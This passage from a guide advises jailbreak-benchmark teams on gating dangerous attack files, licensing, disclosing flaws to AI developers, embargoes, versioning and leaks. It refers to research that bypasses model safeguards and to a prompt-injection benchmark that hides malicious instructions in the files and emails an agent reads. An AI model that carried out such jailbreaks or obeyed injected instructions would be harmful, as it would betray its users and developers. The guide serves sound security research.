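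Happe and Cito call this a gap of roughly four to one. The size of the gap depends on counting even a passing mention of dual use as recognition while applying a strict test for mitigation. If general advice such as hardening a system also counts, the share of papers with mitigation rises to a third. Still, 15 of the 31 papers that recognised dual use offered no countermeasure of any kind.

Authors who discussed dual use weren't more likely to withhold their work. The topic came up in 19 of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, and in 12 of the 27 that didn't. The 23 papers that don't mention a release are hard to interpret, because their authors may have withheld the code for safety, never tidied it up, or published it without noting that in the paper.

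The audit deliberately excludes benchmarks, so these percentages don't describe benchmark teams. An agent that breaks into systems is also a more complete weapon than a list of prompts. The 43% is probably the most relevant result for a benchmark team, since a short availability statement would have removed the doubt in every one of those papers.

Happe and Cito predict that the 2026 ethics rules will produce more discussion of harm without much more mitigation. They want conferences to ask directly about release conditions. By the time their paper came out, USENIX had made its ethics appendix optional for 2027, though it strongly encourages one. USENIX authors must still explain any files they withhold, which is part of what Happe and Cito want.

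### One release, file by file

Suppose a team has built a jailbreak benchmark from 300 seed prompts. It wrote and tuned its own versions of four published attack methods, then applied each to every seed prompt, producing 1,200 finished attack prompts. It also wrote 200 harmless requests to catch models that score well by refusing everything. Sixty of the seed prompts contain details too dangerous to publish. The tuned attacks still work on current downloadable models, so the team withholds their settings.

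| File | Contents | Who can get it | Licence or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| `LICENSE` and `NOTICE` | Full text of Apache 2.0; attributions | Everyone | Accompany the code |
| `harness/` | The test software, including the scorer and its instructions | Everyone | Apache 2.0 |
| `attacks/` | Code for the four methods, at default settings | Everyone | Apache 2.0 |
| `LICENSE-DATA` | Text of CC BY 4.0 and the credit line | Everyone | Accompanies the data |
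| `README.md` and `croissant.json` | The dataset card, and the same facts for software | Everyone | CC BY 4.0 |
| `harmless.jsonl` | The 200 harmless requests | Everyone | CC BY 4.0 |
| `seed_prompts_sanitised.jsonl` | All 300 seed prompts, with placeholders in 60 | Everyone | CC BY 4.0 |
| `verdicts.csv` | One verdict per item and model, with identifiers and no text | Everyone | CC BY 4.0 |
| `CHANGELOG.md` and `commitment.txt` | Version history; the commitment to the random seed | Everyone | CC BY 4.0 |
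| `TERMS.md` | The access agreement | Everyone, before they apply | Accompanies the gated files |
| `attack_parameters.yaml` | The tuned settings and templates | Approved applicants | Access agreement only |
| `attack_prompts.jsonl` | The 1,200 finished attack prompts | Approved applicants | Access agreement only |
| `seed_prompts_full.jsonl` | The 60 seed prompts without placeholders | Approved applicants | Access agreement only |
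| `responses.jsonl` | Everything the tested models wrote | Approved applicants | Access agreement only |
| `random_seed.txt` | The random seed and the secret value behind the commitment | Auditors, until version 1 retires | Confidential |

The team keeps the gated files in a separate repository with no open licence in it. That repository includes the models' responses because a model often quotes the prompt in its answer. For each tested model, `verdicts.csv` has 1,700 rows (300 plain requests, 200 harmless ones and 1,200 attacks), so anyone can recompute the published rates.

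The dataset card is the first page a visitor reads. It should explain where the prompts came from and how the team chose them, which languages they cover, how often the scorer makes mistakes, and which conclusions the benchmark can't support. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, data licences should set out the intended use and limitations. CC BY 4.0 doesn't limit what the data can be used for, so the team states the intended use in the card, where it is only a request.

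The paper and the dataset page should both carry the same availability statement. This one would do:

The harness and attack code are public under Apache 2.0, and the harmless requests, sanitised seed prompts and verdicts under CC BY 4.0. The team withholds the attack parameters, finished attack prompts, 60 full seed prompts and model responses because they could help people misuse current models. Researchers can apply for access to this material through the dataset page and will get a decision within 15 working days. The team will keep the random seed private until it retires version 1, to make training on the exact test items harder. Readers can send questions to the named maintainer or the deputy at the project's shared address.

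The contact details need to include a person's name, so that somebody is responsible, and a shared address that two people read, so that someone still sees requests when one of them is away.

For USENIX, the team would put a copy of the public files in one Zenodo record and the gated files in another with restricted access, and give reviewers access to both. For NeurIPS, it would present the public files as the main contribution. It should ask the organisers in advance about the gated files, because the exception for a private held-out set doesn't mention sharing that set on request. If reviewers need the gated files, they shouldn't have to apply under their own names. NeurIPS suggests that authors create an account with access and give reviewers the login.

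### Notice to developers and embargoes

In nine of the 54 papers in the audit, the researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentions telling the company that made the model. Benchmark teams bypass safeguards hundreds of times, usually on several companies' models.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws to developers. It summarises a longer paper with 34 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups. The form should give the system's name, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy that it violates and, for bad outputs, how often they occur. A benchmark team already has all of this information. It could report, for example, that one attack method succeeded on 84 of 300 requests (28%), and attach the 84 prompts.

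Under the proposal, companies would also promise not to sue researchers who follow their testing rules, and a coordination centre would pass each flaw report to everyone affected. Flaws often transfer from one model to another, so a report to a single company can leave the others exposed. The centre would decide how long to delay public disclosure of a sensitive flaw.

Most of this didn't exist in August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability programmes they had. When Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025, he got only an automated reply. Both writers find jailbreaks or manage people who do, so they have an interest in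 better treatment for people who report them, but anyone can check the programme rules they cite.

The OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks require a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. A benchmark team that submits its attacks to either programme might need the company's consent to publish its benchmark, and might be unable to warn other developers about the attacks. The team should read the terms before it submits anything, and report outside the programme if it can't accept them. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model has no such agreement. Researchers who use it can tell other developers, and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

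FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. This arrangement is close to the centre in the 2025 proposal, but it is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

AIP-Bench is a benchmark with an embargo, a fixed period in which the affected companies have the details and the public doesn't. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 vulnerabilities in three systems that let AI agents shop and pay. Louck notified all three security teams on 6 July 2026 and scheduled the full material for release on 4 October, 90 days later. The preprint, dated 27 July, leaves out the working exploits and the exact locations of the faulty code. By then Google had declined the reports about its payment protocol under its reward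 programme, and the other two organisations hadn't given a substantive answer.

Because Louck set the date in advance, a company couldn't delay publication by staying silent. But attackers also get the details on that date, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaws. Ten of the eleven flaws found in one platform, CoralOS, were still present in the later version he checked.

The 90-day embargo on AIP-Bench is also weaker than it looks, because the preprint came out three weeks into it and explains several flaws in enough detail that a skilled reader could probably find them. The preprint also describes the benchmark as available now in one place and due for release after the embargo in another.

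For jailbreaks of hosted models, a 90-day embargo is a reasonable default, although the period comes from software security and nobody has shown that it suits AI models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, while Google says such problems need long-term work. For downloadable models, an embargo mostly helps the developer improve the next version. The first message to a developer should give the publication date and offer one extension if a fix is under way.

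The conference timetable can leave too little time for this. On 3 December 2026, USENIX will tell authors in its first 2027 cycle whether their papers are accepted, and final papers are due 42 days later, on 14 January. USENIX publishes the papers soon afterward unless the authors ask it to wait until the symposium opens on 11 August. A team in the second cycle would hear on 6 May, 97 days before the symposium. USENIX lets authors contact vendors while a paper is under review, so the simplest plan is to send the notices around the time of submission.

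### Timed release and new versions

The team should decide when to publish its withheld files according to why it withheld them. If the only worry is that developers will train on the test, it can publish the files as soon as a new version replaces them. If the worry is misuse, the date matters less than whether the attacks still work.

In the invented release, the team publishes the random seed and its secret value on the day version 2 replaces version 1. It then runs the tuned attacks on current downloadable models. If the tuned attacks do little better than the default settings, the team publishes their parameters too. Otherwise, it keeps the parameters gated and tests again a year later. Old downloaded models will still be vulnerable, but a skilled user doesn't need a jailbreak for those. The 60 full seed prompts stay gated because dangerous information can remain dangerous after a jailbreak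 stops working.

Every published score needs the benchmark's version number, because a small repair can change results greatly. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the files and emails an AI agent reads. In 39 of its 43 attacks, the harness never delivered the instruction. The scorer also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even for the user's legitimate task. When Shaw re-scored 258 recorded attack runs by what the agent did with the tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

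The original harness saved only percentages, so nobody could have found these errors from its results. For each run, Shaw's replacement saves a manifest listing the model, the defence, a digest of the test suite, the code version, the software packages and the time. It also keeps a full record of every scenario. Shaw audited only one benchmark, so the finding doesn't show how common such errors are, but saving a manifest takes almost no effort and would help with any benchmark.

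The team could number its versions like this:

- 1.0.1 corrects the documentation and leaves every score unchanged.
- 1.1 repairs the scorer or harness. The team re-scores its saved responses and publishes the old and new results side by side. If the repair changes what the models receive, it has to run them again.
- 2.0 has new test items, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those from version 1.

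While a paper is under review, the submitted version has to stay as it is. USENIX freezes the files three days after the deadline. NeurIPS may remove a paper if its dataset changes so much that the reviews no longer apply. Repairs should go into a new version with its own number.

### Takedowns, leaks and handover

A takedown changes the benchmark's scores as well as its contents. If the invented team removes three seed prompts at their owner's request, the twelve attack prompts made from them go too, which leaves 1,188. The team should recompute its published rates on the remaining prompts and issue a new version. The prompt bank described earlier has sensible deadlines for handling takedown requests.

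The page for a withdrawn dataset should stay online, with the date, the reason and a link to any replacement. NeurIPS tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them, and researchers can follow that rule only if they know about the withdrawal. A team that published at USENIX should also explain its reason to the organisers before restricting a public file, because restricting non-sensitive files violates the conference's 2026 rules. A good reason would be that the file has turned out to be dangerous.

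If gated prompts appear in public, the maintainers should act in roughly this order:

1. Save a private copy of the leak and use the canary strings to find out whose copy it was.
2. Ask the hosting site to remove it.
3. Warn the developers whose models the prompts work on.
4. Suspend the recipient's access while they explain what happened.
5. Announce the date of the leak and the version affected, without linking to the files.

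If prompts leak, the team should publish the date of the leak promptly, even if doing so is embarrassing. A company that tests a model after that date may have trained on the leaked prompts, perhaps without knowing it, and readers need the date to judge the model's score. The team should also release the next version sooner than planned, because taking the leaked prompts down doesn't undo the leak.

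Maintainers leave, especially when they are students. At least two people should have full control of the repositories, through an organisation's account and not a personal one. A short handover file should record where the access log, the signed agreements and the secret value for the commitment are kept, and when the next review of the gated files is due. An agreement with a university or company will outlast any one employee's time there, so it is a good idea for the team's own institution to sign too.

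The team should also decide in advance what happens if nobody takes over. An institutional archive could store the gated files, but somebody still has to judge the access requests. If no one will, it is better to stop accepting requests and say so on the page than to leave up a form that nobody reads. The files shouldn't become public by default, because the team can't predict how dangerous they will be by then.

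### Faults that a reviewer can spot

A reviewer can find most of these faults in the paper and the public files, without any special access.

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The paper says "available on request" and nothing more | List each withheld file, with the reason, the way to apply and the time to a decision |
| The paper says "seeds withheld" | Say whether it means seed prompts or random seeds |
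| The dataset page shows a licence, but the download doesn't include its text or a link | Add the licence file and the credit line, and check the download from an outside account |
| The gated files carry CC BY 4.0 or Apache 2.0 | Replace the open licence with the access agreement before approving anyone |
| Public transcripts contain gated prompts | Move the transcripts behind the gate and publish verdicts with identifiers |
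| The results are only percentages | Publish a verdict for every item and a manifest for every run |
| A system with no defence has a high rate of "false rejections" | Look for tasks that the test environment makes impossible, since there is no defence to reject anything |
| The attacks work on named products, but the paper doesn't mention notice | Say which developers the team told, on what date, and when any embargo ends |
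| A score has no version number | Add the benchmark version, the model version and the date of the run |
| The only contact is one student's email address | Add a deputy, a shared address and a handover plan |
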